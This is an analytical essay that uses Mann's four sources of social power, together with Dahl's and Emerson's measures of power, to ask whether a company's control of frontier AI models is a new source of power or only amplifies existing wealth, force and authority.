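# What evidence would show that control of advanced AI is an independent source of social power?

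## What a source of social power is

In sociology, social power is people's capacity to get others to act, or to achieve together what none of them could achieve alone. The sociologist Michael Mann published a four-volume history of it between 1986 and 2013. In his account, its four sources are ideological, economic, military and political. Other sociologists have adopted, shortened or lengthened this list.

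A few companies now have AI control, meaning that they decide how the most capable AI models are trained, what purposes those models serve and who may use them. (The same phrase also names a branch of AI safety research, which is a different matter.) AI control may be an independent source of power, it may only strengthen people who already have money, soldiers or votes, or it may be ordinary ownership of a valuable asset. To choose among these answers, we first need to know what makes something a source of power, and Mann's theory is a good place to look.

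### Overlapping networks

In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (2012), Mann defines power as the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. People seek power for many different ends, and Mann lists the means of achieving them rather than the ends themselves. He treats a source of power as a kind of organization that lets people reach their goals, whatever those goals are.

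Mann also sees a society as a place where several networks happen to overlap heavily, and rejects the usual picture of a container whose economy, government, army and religion all end at the same border. In the first volume (1986), he wrote that human beings are "social, but not societal". They raise children with one set of people, trade with another, worship with a third and fight alongside a fourth, and these sets need not coincide. The sets tend to converge, because production needs shared norms, armed defence and courts, but they never do so completely.

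The networks also differ in reach. G. William Domhoff, an American sociologist who uses Mann's theory to study who holds power in the United States, points out that for most of history armies ranged further than trade or government. Even so, he notes in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that until quite recently an army could carry food for a march of only 50 or 60 miles and then had to find food locally, which is the kind of logistical limit that interests Mann.

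Mann chose his four sources of social power for the organizational means each offers, not for the strength of the desires behind them. People want sex and company at least as badly as they want government, but his list includes neither desire. Strong demand for AI would therefore not by itself make control of AI a source of power.

No source is the ultimate one, either. One or two usually dominate at a given time and place, and people can convert one into another. In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (2012), Domhoff gives the Iranian revolution of 1979 as a case of religious power generating military power. He also borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of power to energy, which changes form and has no primary form. Conversion makes the AI question hard because an AI company that gets its way with a government may be exercising a new kind of power, or it may be using power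 converted from an old source.

### The four sources

Ideological power comes from the human need for ultimate meaning, shared norms and common ritual. The main European example is the Catholic Church. After the western Roman Empire broke up, dozens of weak states shared its territory, and none could keep order across all of it. The Church supplied what Mann calls normative pacification, rules of conduct that bound people living under different rulers. Private property and trade developed under the protection of these rules.

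Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature. Of the four sources, it enters daily life most routinely, since most people work for about a third of the day, and its effects build up slowly. By the time European trade was flourishing, between about 1150 and 1250, merchants and artisans had institutions whose autonomy Mann considers unmatched in other civilizations. Domhoff contrasts this with China, where large agricultural surpluses and trading networks existed but remained under state control.

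Military power is organized physical violence. Between 1302 and 1315, foot soldiers with spears, fighting in disciplined close formation, defeated mounted nobles in a series of battles. Until then, feudal lords had dominated the peasantry with their own armed force. This change in how men fought altered the lords' relation to kings, because the lords increasingly needed a state that could raise a standing army of infantry to protect their lands.

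Political power, in Mann's narrow sense, belongs only to states and comes from the usefulness of regulating a territory centrally. A state can have this power of its own even when it is poor. A European state around 1505, for example, did very little. It paid for the king's household and a few counsellors, judged the highest cases, regulated trade across its borders, issued coins and fought an occasional war with the help of loyal barons. All this almost certainly took less than one per cent of national wealth. Yet people needed somebody to settle disputes across the whole territory, and Domhoff argues that no other network can do that for long.

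### Power over others and power with others

Mann distinguishes distributive from collective power. Distributive power is the power of some people over others, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Collective power, an idea he took from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, is the power people gain over third parties or nature by cooperating. Most real relations involve both. Workers and employers, for example, fight over wages but need each other to make anything. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010, and the average lifespan doubled.

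Cooperation and domination can grow separately, at least for a time. Domhoff thinks cooperation came first in human history and large-scale domination much later. In small hunting and gathering groups, he writes, ordinary members kept would-be bosses in check with gossip and shunning, and killed them if that failed. Ordinary members lost the ability to replace their leaders only when large permanent hierarchies developed.

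Evidence for a new source of power has to show some distributive power held by the people who control the model. Much of the excitement about AI concerns collective power. If a model helps chemists find a drug, humanity can do something it could not do before, but this does not show that the model's maker can get anyone to do anything.

Mann also distinguishes authoritative power, which works by command and conscious obedience (as in an army), from diffused power, which constrains people without anyone giving an order (as in a market). People often experience market constraints as natural and hardly notice them, so researchers who looked only for orders and obedience would miss a good deal of AI companies' influence.

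Power of any type depends on a network or organization. Ralph Schroeder, a sociologist at Oxford, calls this view organizational materialism in *The IEMP model and its critics* (2006), a commentary whose title uses the initials of Mann's four sources. He puts it this way: if an idea "is not in a network or in an organization, it can't do anything". His example is Mann's treatment of the French Revolution. Mann grants that revolutionary ideology mattered enormously in France but doubts that it transformed much elsewhere, because the revolutionaries had no organizations able to spread it far, and military defeat in 1815 contained what was left. The rule helps guard against overstating the power of ideas, and it applies equally well to algorithms. A capable model on a disk has no social power. Some organization has to run it, grant or refuse access to it, and make other people care about being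 refused.

### How new power appears

Mann explains how new forms of power arise through what he calls interstitial emergence, in which new power networks grow in the gaps between existing institutions and around their edges. This is possible because the four sources of power are not tied to a fixed set of institutions. Sometimes people build these networks as a deliberate challenge. Often they are only pursuing their own goals with whatever means they find, and their networks outgrow the existing institutions without anyone intending it.

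His main example is the bourgeoisie, the town-based class of merchants and manufacturers whose rise Karl Marx described. Mann argues that townsmen linked up with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, and treated the resources of all of them as goods for sale. These links formed two new networks that ran through feudal society without fitting its ranks. One was about the size of a medium-sized state, and the other stretched much further, across what later scholars called the world system. Mann concludes that the bourgeois revolution created new societies rather than changing the character of an existing one. In the usual account, the bourgeoisie rose within feudal society until it displaced the nobility, but Mann thinks that when Marx described the actual history, his account was like Mann's own.

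As trade spread, the merchants needed protection from bandits and petty rulers, gained an interest in wars that would open markets, and lent kings money for larger armies. By Domhoff's account, capitalism and the nation-state then grew strong together and subordinated the Church and the independent armies. A network can begin in the gaps between existing institutions and later become thoroughly entangled with the state, so AI's entanglement with the state in 2026 does not by itself rule out a separate origin.

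In setting out this argument, Mann quotes the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, who lists developments that bring "far-reaching dislocations" in the ruling class: a new source of wealth appears, an old religion declines, a new one is born, a new current of ideas spreads, or "the practical importance of knowledge grows". Mosca describes the whole history of civilization as a conflict between dominant groups, which try to monopolize political power and pass it on to their heirs, and new forces that break in.

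Mosca treats knowledge as distinct from wealth, which may suggest that it is an independent source of power. But dislocation in a ruling class could mean that the knowledgeable take over, or only that rulers who hire the knowledgeable beat those who do not. Mann objects that Mosca's elites rise and fall within the same social space, whereas the bourgeoisie created a new one. By Mann's stricter standard, a change in who rules would be weak evidence. New patterns of connection between people whom older institutions had kept apart would be much stronger evidence.

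### Why no source is ever pure

The sources are kinds of power, and an actual organization nearly always draws on several of them. Mann calls this "the promiscuity of organizations and functions". Churches own land, armies build roads, and firms hire guards. The mix can change over time. A medieval European state was, in his words, "overwhelmingly, narrowly political", while a modern one also manages an economy.

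A source of social power can depend on other sources. By Domhoff's account, each of the four has always presupposed the rest. The medieval Church, for example, relied on estates, rents and at times armies. Control of AI could therefore still be a source even though AI companies need investors' money, electricity from regulated grids and courts to enforce their contracts. The evidence would have to show influence that the other sources, taken together, do not explain.

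### Disputes over the list

Most classical theorists made do with three sources and treated armed force as part of the state. Mann's separation of military from political power is the most distinctive feature of his model and, as Schroeder remarks, a contentious one. Domhoff defends it on three grounds. Most states in history did not control all the armed force on the territory they claimed to regulate. Armies outside any government's control have made conquests. And even inside a modern state the army keeps its own hierarchy, its own morale and a sense of being set apart, which is how ambitious officers come to overthrow governments. (In his online exposition he adds that the earliest states had little or no military capability.)

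All of these observations concern the separation of one source of power from another. Domhoff distinguishes violence from administration by citing cases in which somebody had one without the other or used one against the other, rather than by arguing that they differ by nature. This is the best available model for an argument about AI. Anyone who wants to add AI control to the list should be able to produce similar cases, in which the people who controlled AI were not those who held wealth or state authority, and the two groups used their power for conflicting ends.

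Other critics think the list leaves out technology. In *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions* (2016), the Finnish sociologist Risto Heiskala proposed six sources: natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political. He explained the additions in a later article, *Pitäisikö yhteiskuntatieteet avata?* ("Should the social sciences be opened?"). Artefactual power covers the resources in objects and infrastructure, and the traditions, such as science and engineering, that develop them. Natural power covers advantages of habitat, heredity and population. Heiskala added these sources largely because of the environmental crisis. Mann himself considers the crisis the most important problem for social science, but Heiskala argues that the four sources are poorly suited to analysing it.

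AI would fit comfortably under Heiskala's artefactual heading, but that alone would not show that it is an independent source of social power. Heiskala calls his two additions non-social sources and defends this broad use of "power" by noting that we also speak of electric power, which is not power over anybody. When he applies the scheme to the rise of populism, he treats social media as the artefactual element. It weakened the old gatekeepers of news and let anyone spread a message almost free of charge, but he adds that the other sources determine the effects of this capacity. One could therefore accept all six sources and still believe that AI only strengthens whoever is already powerful.

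In 2006 Schroeder made the deeper criticism that Mann's scheme leaves science and technology as "extra-social forces", which change everything from outside and which the theory does not explain. Yet they must explain much of the vast increase in collective power that Mann credits to the two industrial revolutions. In a chapter of *Global Powers* (2016), a volume he edited, Schroeder argued that technoscientific culture is a separate source of power. His own scheme has politics, economy and culture as its three main headings. It places technoscience, the combination of science and technology, within culture, though technoscience also reshapes the other two.

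Schroeder had made much the same case in works of 2007 and 2011, where he counted science as an autonomous structure of modern societies beside market capitalism and the state. Mann answered them in his third volume, in 2012. He agreed that science differs from every earlier form of knowledge because it transforms the material world, and that it has greatly increased what human groups can do. But he thought it had "very little distributive power", because scientists rarely try to command anyone's obedience. They build techniques of power and then place them at the service of others, as with nuclear energy, which came under the control of economic, political and military power holders. Schroeder had conceded that scientific institutions have almost no capacity to mobilize a social movement. Mann admitted that the case complicates his model, but he kept his list of power sources at four.

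This exchange matters for AI because Mann's reply rests on how scientists have behaved and who ended up with their inventions, and either could be different for another technology. His reply would also apply to the makers of AI if they hand their models over to states and investors, as the physicists handed over the bomb, but it may not if they keep the models and set conditions on their use.

An institution can also fall between a full source of power and a mere tool. In *The internet in theory* (2018), Schroeder argues that the media are not a further power alongside his three. Journalism is autonomous in that it has its own profession and norms. But it shapes the course of a society only when it produces political, cultural or economic change, and apart from growing and becoming more differentiated, it "does nothing on its own". AI companies could likewise be independent in their internal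 workings and pervasive in their effects without being a separate source of power.

Some of this disagreement may be about classification. Heiskala reads Mann's four sources as analytical tools, so a fifth would be justified if it explained things that the four explain badly. Schroeder reads them as features that emerge from social life itself, which would make a fifth more like a discovery. In practice the two readings call for much the same evidence, though on Heiskala's we might conclude only that the longer list is more convenient.

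### Who holds AI control in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and an AI holder is an organization with AI control over such a model. In December 2026, three American companies clearly qualify as AI holders: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). Whether any other developer qualifies is a matter of judgment. Meta and SpaceX's AI division also develop advanced models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's permission, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the frontier. These developers chose how to train their models, but they gave up most of their say over who uses them and for what when they published the parameters.

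Using a model is different from controlling it. More than a billion people use AI, and some users, such as a large army, may get more from it than its maker does, but they use it on terms that the holder sets. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names. Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is generally available. Mythos is available only to organizations that apply and that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. A bank that runs Fable all day has no say in what the safeguards block or who qualifies for Mythos, and it can't use the stronger models that the leading companies keep for themselves.

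AI control is a matter of degree, since governments can restrict what a holder does with its model and suppliers can refuse to provide it with chips. A company does not become an AI holder just by making chips or owning data centres that holders need, because this does not let it decide how to train the model or who may use it. A shareholder who takes dividends and leaves those decisions to the company is not a holder either.

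## What the rival views predict

People who ask whether control of AI is an independent source of power may mean at least four things by "independent". Each meaning leads to a claim that could turn out false, and evidence that refutes one claim may not refute another.

### Four senses of independence

In one sense, AI control is independent if an organization can gain it without first having much money, armed force, state authority or public following. It is not independent in this sense if every AI holder had plenty of one of these before it had a frontier model. The order of events matters because a company that raises billions after investors have seen its early models is in a different position from one that had billions at the start.

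AI control could also be independent in its effects. Suppose two companies are equally rich, popular and close to the government, but only one decides who may use a frontier model. If AI control is a source of power in this sense, that company should get more compliance from others. If both get the same compliance, AI control adds nothing. This sense is closest to the separate-source view, which holds that AI control gives people influence that the four established sources cannot explain. Showing that someone gained control of AI without much prior power would not be enough to support this view, since many fortunes began small and still work as ordinary money.

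Independence can also mean that those who control AI can convert that control into the other sources of social power. They can sell access to a model, but this proves little, because owners of oil wells and farmland can sell things too. A more demanding claim is that they can turn AI control into force or authority without selling anything first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the extreme possibility that a group outside any government builds an automated military from scratch. If the group bought its drones with revenue from customers, its military power would come mostly from money. AI control would produce that power much more directly if the group's models designed the drones and ran the factories.

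The last sense is self-rule, which means that AI holders set the rules for their models and keep them when governments, investors or big customers object. The claim fails if outsiders can rewrite those rules whenever they care enough. But self-rule and power don't always occur together. Journalists follow their own norms, but Schroeder does not count the media as a separate power. Conversely, an army that obeys elected ministers has military power even though it does not choose its own wars.

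None of these senses requires AI control to work without other sources of power. Mann's own four sources, including military power, would fail such a requirement. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum of essays on technology billionaires, Sarah Logan recalls the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became the dominant providers of protection because they were best at extracting the revenue that war required. On this account, military power has depended on taxes for centuries.

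It matters more whether those who supply AI holders with chips, electricity and investment also decide how the holders use their models. Merchants paid taxes that funded armies, but this did not give them command of the armies.

### AI control as a separate source

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose the most radical change to the usual picture of society by adding certain AI systems as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises. They count something as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or overrule it. They apply this criterion to a fraud-detection system whose warning leads a bank to freeze an account, and to navigation software that reroutes millions of drivers. The criterion concerns how institutions behave towards a system,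 so the system need not be conscious.

A market shapes everybody's behaviour but does not meet the criterion, because prices emerge from the choices of many participants and nobody can trace them to one organized body that set them. An AI system, by contrast, has identifiable boundaries and produces particular outputs, which people can contest and regulators can address.

This argument supports the separate-source view less than it may seem to. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat AI systems as the actors, whereas the separate-source view is about the people who control them. Many of their examples, such as credit scoring and screening job applicants, involve systems that banks and employers run for their own purposes, and the developer of a frontier model may not be involved.

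A new actor also does not necessarily bring a new source of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, citing Mann among others, divide power into economic, authoritative, physical, narrative and epistemic types. The first four correspond roughly to Mann's economic, political, military and ideological power, so an AI system that used them would be a new actor using existing sources. Epistemic power, which they define as control over raw data and information systems, fits Mann's scheme less well. His ideological power concerns meaning, norms and ritual, which have little to do with a system that decides which insurance claims look suspicious. Epistemic power is therefore a reasonable starting point for an argument that there is a fifth source.

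They also concede that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", because it comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on a system. In 2020, the British government cancelled school exams during the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign A-level grades. The algorithm systematically downgraded students from disadvantaged schools, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. It had power over students only while the government accepted its results, so its power looks much more like state authority exercised through software than like a rival to the state. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that organizations often redesign their procedures around an AI system until removing it becomes very disruptive, so a frontier model may be harder to drop than a grading formula.

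Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, comes closer to the question by attributing power to companies. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), he argued that large technology companies had become sovereign over digital space, which they created and whose rules they write. He pointed to the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. The companies chose to do this themselves while, in his account, Congress and the courts could not respond. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) makes the general claim that influence in the emerging order depends on control over data, algorithms and servers, and no longer on territory and military might.

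Bremmer recognizes that companies have shaped politics before, but argues that even the East India Company and Exxon operated in physical space and through governments. This understates what the older companies could do. Maha Rafi Atal, who introduces the forum, notes that colonial companies had their own armies, and that company-states conquered territory and dealt with other states as sovereigns. But these examples do little to support Bremmer's view, because military power is enough to explain the companies' sovereignty, and technology companies have no comparable armies.

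Bremmer's later example, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), is better. He recounts how Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online through its Starlink satellites after Russia invaded in 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval vessels with drones, Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Alina Utrata, another contributor to the forum, writes instead that Musk disabled access, but her main point holds in either case. Lobbyists, and investors who threaten to leave a country, must persuade an official to act, whereas the operator of a system that a state depends on can withhold it directly.

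Starlink is a satellite network, but the same mechanism could apply to AI. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Segal calls the leading AI developers powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. He thinks technology companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

Bremmer supplies much of the case against his own view. In 2021 he granted that servers, staff and money sit on territory where states can enforce their laws. By 2025 he thought that frontier technologies could not grow without state support, that state power and technology power were fusing in the United States, and that Chinese companies served the Communist Party. The political scientist Daniel Drezner rejects the idea of a "technopolar" world entirely in his reply, *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. As with merchants and kings, control of AI could still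 be a separate source of power after such a fusion, but it would be much harder to detect.

### AI as an amplifier

On the amplifier view, AI strengthens whichever sources of power its user already has. Shevlane and Dafoe developed the most detailed version in an unpublished paper, *The Machinery of Power* (2021). They start from political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, which closely resembles Mann's, and ask what work one party, A, must do to change the behaviour of another, B. In their account, A must collect information about B, process it to decide on a response, and carry out that response, which may be a restriction, an incentive, an instruction or an attempt at persuasion.

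AI helps mainly with the processing. It can interpret text, images and speech, identify individuals, judge behaviour against rules and predict how people will react. A government needs all of this to enforce a rule against millions of people, and a company needs it to supervise its workers. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore call AI a general-purpose power technology, by analogy with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which affect many parts of the economy.

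But A also needs what Shevlane and Dafoe call "background power resources", such as legal authority, reputation or money. In their example, the US government took seven years to produce tables from its 1880 census, but only two years for the more complicated 1890 census, when it used punched-card machines. The machines greatly improved what officials could learn about the population, but those officials already had the authority to run a census and act on the results. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the spread of AI will not necessarily spread power, and that in many areas AI will multiply the force of existing authority.

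Their theory leaves room for the separate-source view. Their list of power resources includes the "platform power" that technology companies have because many people use their services. If a company could build up such a resource by controlling a model, AI control would belong on the list alongside money and legal authority. They also discuss products that restrict their own users, such as the hijacked truck whose automatic brakes stopped it early in the 2016 terrorist attack on a Berlin Christmas market. The AI holder writes a frontier model's safeguards, which restrict its users in a similar way. The theory thus explains how an AI holder might control a police force, as well as how AI helps the police control citizens.

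Ding and Dafoe (2021) make the amplifier view more specific. In *Engines of Power*, they argue that general-purpose technologies give the greatest military advantage to forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. They use electricity as their historical case and then apply the argument to AI. If they are right, when two armies have access to the same model, the one with more industry behind it will benefit more.

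Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, find that both states and companies gain from AI. A state can use it for weapons, tax enforcement and personalized propaganda, and a company can use it to watch employees and strengthen its market position. They expect the two to cooperate and compete, but do not expect companies to replace states. Their position is milder than the claim that governments always win, because they think AI can also increase corporate power.

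Several authors see the state as the dominant power. In the forum on technology billionaires, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that rivalry between the United States and China has drawn technology companies into national strategy, so that corporate power often serves the state. *Digital Disintegration* describes "techno-blocs", coalitions that coordinate control over the inputs to AI and exclude outsiders. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that governments capture the companies whose technology has become critical to national security, the reverse of regulatory capture, in which companies bend public institutions to their own interests. If this is the general pattern, AI holders should lose to a government that considers the matter important enough.

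### AI as capital

The capital view is simpler. It holds that a frontier model is a valuable asset, and that its owners have the same kind of influence that owners of valuable assets have always had. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a clear mechanism for this. Advanced AI may continue to require heavy investment and knowledge that companies keep to themselves, in which case few companies could compete. Those few could dominate a large part of the world economy, because people can use AI for many kinds of mental work and companies can deliver it anywhere.

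Market power would then become political power. Carvalho thinks that an AI sector in this position could deny a country access to critical applications, which he compares to a national strike. He presents this as unlikely but dangerous, and it depends on how easily and cheaply rivals can catch up with the best models. If they catch up quickly, the owners lose both their profits and their leverage.

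The capital view can also be applied to states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI chips as the currency of economic power. A country with capable AI agents and enough chips to run them can in effect turn capital into labour, so a small population limits it less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) adds finance, infrastructure, supply chains and cloud platforms to the list of economic assets, and denies that AI drives social change on its own. On this account, the owner of a model may have less power than the companies and investors it relies on.

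Logan applies a similar argument to data, which technology companies collect and accumulate as capital. She notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 63 per cent of the world market for cloud computing, the rented computing power that many governments use to run their services. This helps to explain why states find it hard to tax or regulate these companies. It also shows that a company can make governments depend on it without controlling a frontier model.

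The capital view becomes impossible to refute if "economic power" covers every case in which somebody has something others need, because any influence an AI holder gains then counts as economic. The view is testable only if it means that influence follows ownership and money. It would then predict that an AI company does about as well in politics as an equally rich oil company or bank, and that investors eventually overrule managers who sacrifice too much profit.

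Atal points out that many technology companies have two classes of shares, which let founders keep control and pursue political aims at the expense of profit. A founder who overrides the other shareholders may therefore only be using the voting rights attached to his shares. His power would then come from property rather than from control of AI, since a founder with similar shares could do the same in a shoe company.

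### Where the predictions differ

The amplifier and capital views differ on who benefits from AI, but on both, control of AI is not a new source of power. On the amplifier view, the main winners are users who were already strong, such as a large army that licenses a model. On the capital view, the winners are the model's owners, who charge the army for it. Both could be partly right, since a model can strengthen its user and also enrich its owner. On the separate-source view, controlling the model also brings influence beyond these two effects.

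The last column of the table lists observations that two of the views predict equally well. Such an observation may be evidence against the remaining view, but it cannot be used to choose between the two that predict it.

| Test | Separate-source view | Amplifier view | Capital view | Shared by two views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting without wealth, force or legitimacy | Some organizations gain AI control with little of these; money and official backing come later, because of the model | Organizations that are already strong, or their protégés, gain and keep AI control | Founders may start poor, but success follows the capital they raise | A poor start-up becomes rich (separate-source and capital) |
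| Who gets access | Holders apply criteria of their own, and even rich or powerful applicants cannot get round a refusal | Leading states, armies and firms get the best access | Access follows ability to pay, and holders refuse customers mainly to protect profits | Rich organizations get the best models (amplifier and capital) |
| Networks among AI holders | Holders build lasting ties and common rules that cut across states and markets | Ties follow states and their alliances | Ties follow ownership, investment and supply contracts | Companies do business across borders (separate-source and capital) |
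| Conflicts with governments | Holders sometimes win by withholding a model, where equally rich firms would lose | Governments win when their core interests are at stake | AI firms win about as often as equally rich firms, by the same means | A company wins one dispute (separate-source and capital); a government forces a company to comply (amplifier and capital) |
| Dependence or money | Influence follows others' need for the model, even when the holder's wealth stays the same | Influence goes mainly to users who were already strong | Influence follows revenue, investment and political spending | A good cheap rival reduces the holder's influence (separate-source and capital) |

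Much of the most dramatic evidence belongs in the last column. A company cutting off a country, for example, would fit both Segal's claim that AI developers are geopolitical actors and Carvalho's view, which predicts the same behaviour from companies with great market power. To choose between them, we would need to know whether an equally wealthy supplier of another important product could have obtained the same concession.

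Both views also predict that the holder will lose influence when a cheap rival appears. The separate-source view predicts this because others need the holder's model less, and the capital view because the holder's profits fall. To tell the views apart, it would help to find a case in which a substitute appears but the holder stays just as rich, perhaps because it has another profitable business.

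### Two known cases

Military power should pass the tests, since it is already on Mann's list, and electricity supply should fail them, since nobody counts it as a separate source even though it is very important.

Conflicts with governments provide good evidence that military power is an independent source of social power. The English Parliament created the New Model Army in 1645 and paid for it. In December 1648, soldiers kept many members of Parliament out of the House of Commons and arrested others, mainly because those members wanted a settlement with the king. Parliament had the legal authority and the power to tax, yet the army won. Its influence came from armed force, not political donations. Military power also passes the test of origins, at least sometimes, since conquerors have often gained their soldiers before their riches, and Domhoff's examples include armies outside any government's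 control.

The other tests give worse results. Access to armed force has usually followed existing wealth and rank, because kings and rich cities could pay soldiers and peasants could not. On this evidence alone, military power would look like an amplifier. Modern armies also mostly stay within the state, and their alliances follow those of their governments, so they would fail the network test if it required ties across borders. A separate chain of command and strong loyalty among members should therefore also count as evidence of a network.

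The conflict test can also mislead. In most democracies, generals lose when they disagree with elected leaders, yet military power is still a source of social power. A few defeats for AI companies would show that governments have power over them, but not that AI control adds no power. Repeated defeats over the companies' own rules for their models would be stronger evidence against independence, because they would suggest that the companies had AI control only with the government's permission.

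Electricity fails several tests, as it should. Thomas Edison built his lighting business with money from J. P. Morgan and other financiers. Suppliers usually have to serve any customer who pays, and they have almost no say in what people do with the current. Once the British government decided to take over the industry, it was able to nationalize it in 1948.

The network test is less reliable here. Electricity grids cross national borders, and the organizations that run them follow common technical rules. Under a loose version of the test, this would count as evidence of a new source of power. To exclude electricity, we have to ask whether members use their ties not only to keep the system running but also to get outsiders to do things.

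The test of dependence is a poor one because dependence can give people great political influence without any new source of power. In May 1974 loyalist strikers in Northern Ireland, who opposed a new government shared between unionists and nationalists, cut the electricity supply with the help of power-station workers. The government collapsed within two weeks. The strikers were not rich, and their hold over electricity was a large part of their leverage, although loyalist paramilitaries also enforced the strike. In Mann's terms this was mostly the economic power of workers who can stop production, with some armed force added.

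To tell AI control apart from a power-station strike, we should look for lasting influence that the holder can direct. Workers who shut down a power station cut off hospitals along with everyone else, and they lose their wages meanwhile. An AI holder may be able to serve one customer and refuse another, or permit one use and forbid another, while the rest of its business continues. If it can also use this selectivity to change customers' behaviour, it has a kind of influence that an electricity supplier normally lacks.

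The comparison with electricity may also be too simple. *Engines of Power* compares AI to electricity because both are pervasive, keep improving and combine well with other technologies. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are more like print, markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize information and help people coordinate on a large scale. They add that centralized ownership of the models may let owners take the gains at other people's expense, which is consistent with the capital view.

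Print is the harder case for these tests. It helped spread the ideas of the Enlightenment and the French Revolution across borders, and publishers could refuse to print a work. Yet Mann's four sources account for its effects reasonably well, as ideology spread through a profitable trade. A rejected author could also try another publisher. An AI holder is in much the same position if the customers it refuses can get an equally good model elsewhere.

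## How to measure influence while holding wealth, force and legitimacy constant

To measure how much influence a company gets from controlling a frontier model, we have to compare what other people did with what they would have done if the company had not controlled one. Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) uses this kind of comparison to define power. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would conclude that he has power over them, because they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic into a side street does have power over the drivers, because most of them would otherwise have gone straight ahead.

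### Dahl's measure

Dahl expresses the difference as a number. Suppose that A wants B to do something. Let p₁ be the probability that B does it if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, M, is then:

M = p₁ − p₂

In one of his examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for the increase on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so M is 0.3. In another, a professor threatens to fail a student who does not read a certain book over the holidays. The threat raises the chance that the student reads it from 0.01 to 0.99, so M is 0.98. If M is zero, A has no power over B in this matter. M can also be negative, as when a boy goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn.

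Each value of M applies to a particular act and a particular response. In Dahl's terms, the base of A's power is the resources A can draw on, the means are the ways A uses them, and the scope is the responses A can obtain. A president's base includes patronage, and promising somebody a judgeship is a means of using it. For an AI holder, the base would be control of advanced AI, the means might be a threat to withhold the model, and the scope might be the terms of a government contract.

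Dahl notes that researchers comparing two bases of power have to hold other factors constant. A high M for an AI holder therefore means little until we also know M for an organization with as much wealth, force and legitimacy but no frontier model. Those being influenced must be comparable too. Dahl points out that persuading 49 undergraduates to support a bill is not equivalent to persuading 49 senators. Similarly, an AI company that dictates terms to 49 start-ups has done less than an oil company that dictates terms to 49 governments.

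Dahl and two colleagues tried to apply these ideas by ranking 34 US senators by their influence on foreign policy and taxes between 1946 and 1954. They needed to know what each senator had done before each vote, but no systematic record existed, so they treated his vote as a sign of his earlier efforts. As a result, a senator who did nothing but guess which side would win and vote with it would rank at the top, which Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon.

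An AI company that endorses a law shortly before it passes may be a chameleon in this sense. To rule this out, researchers need evidence, perhaps from letters and responses to public consultations, of what the company asked for while officials were still undecided or opposed. They also need to know who first suggested an idea. Dahl describes a corporation whose president gets immediate compliance with every new policy, but an investigator discovers that the head of sales had suggested each policy to him first.

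### Emerson on dependence

Dahl's measure works best when somebody visibly tries to get something. But a government may also give way to a company it relies on before the company has asked for anything. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offers a way to study power that nobody is currently using. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and equates it with B's dependence on A:

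power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with the value B places on what A controls, and falls as it gets easier for B to obtain the same thing elsewhere. The cost of switching counts as part of the difficulty of obtaining it elsewhere. Emerson leaves how the two factors combine to empirical research, so his equation gives the direction in which power should change but not a numerical value.

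A tax office that uses a frontier model to check returns depends heavily on the AI holder if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work and no other model can do it. If a rival's model would do nearly as well, the office depends on the holder only a little, however useful the work is. The holder may also depend on the government for permits or revenue. Emerson therefore measures one party's advantage as its power over the other minus the other's power over it. A government that badly needs a model could still have the advantage over the holder.

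On this theory, power becomes visible only when one party demands something that the other does not want to give, so an AI holder that never makes such a demand will not show up in a list of won and lost decisions. Its customers' behavior may still reveal its power, because Emerson expects the weaker party to try to restore the balance. He lists four ways to do this: losing interest in what the stronger party controls, finding another supplier, giving the stronger party something it comes to value (his example is status), or joining with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to go.

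A government that pays to develop a domestic model when it could rent a better one for less may be trying to gain another supplier. Such spending is better evidence of dependence than a minister's speech, which costs almost nothing. But governments also fund technology for jobs and prestige, so researchers would still have to find out why this government funded its own model.

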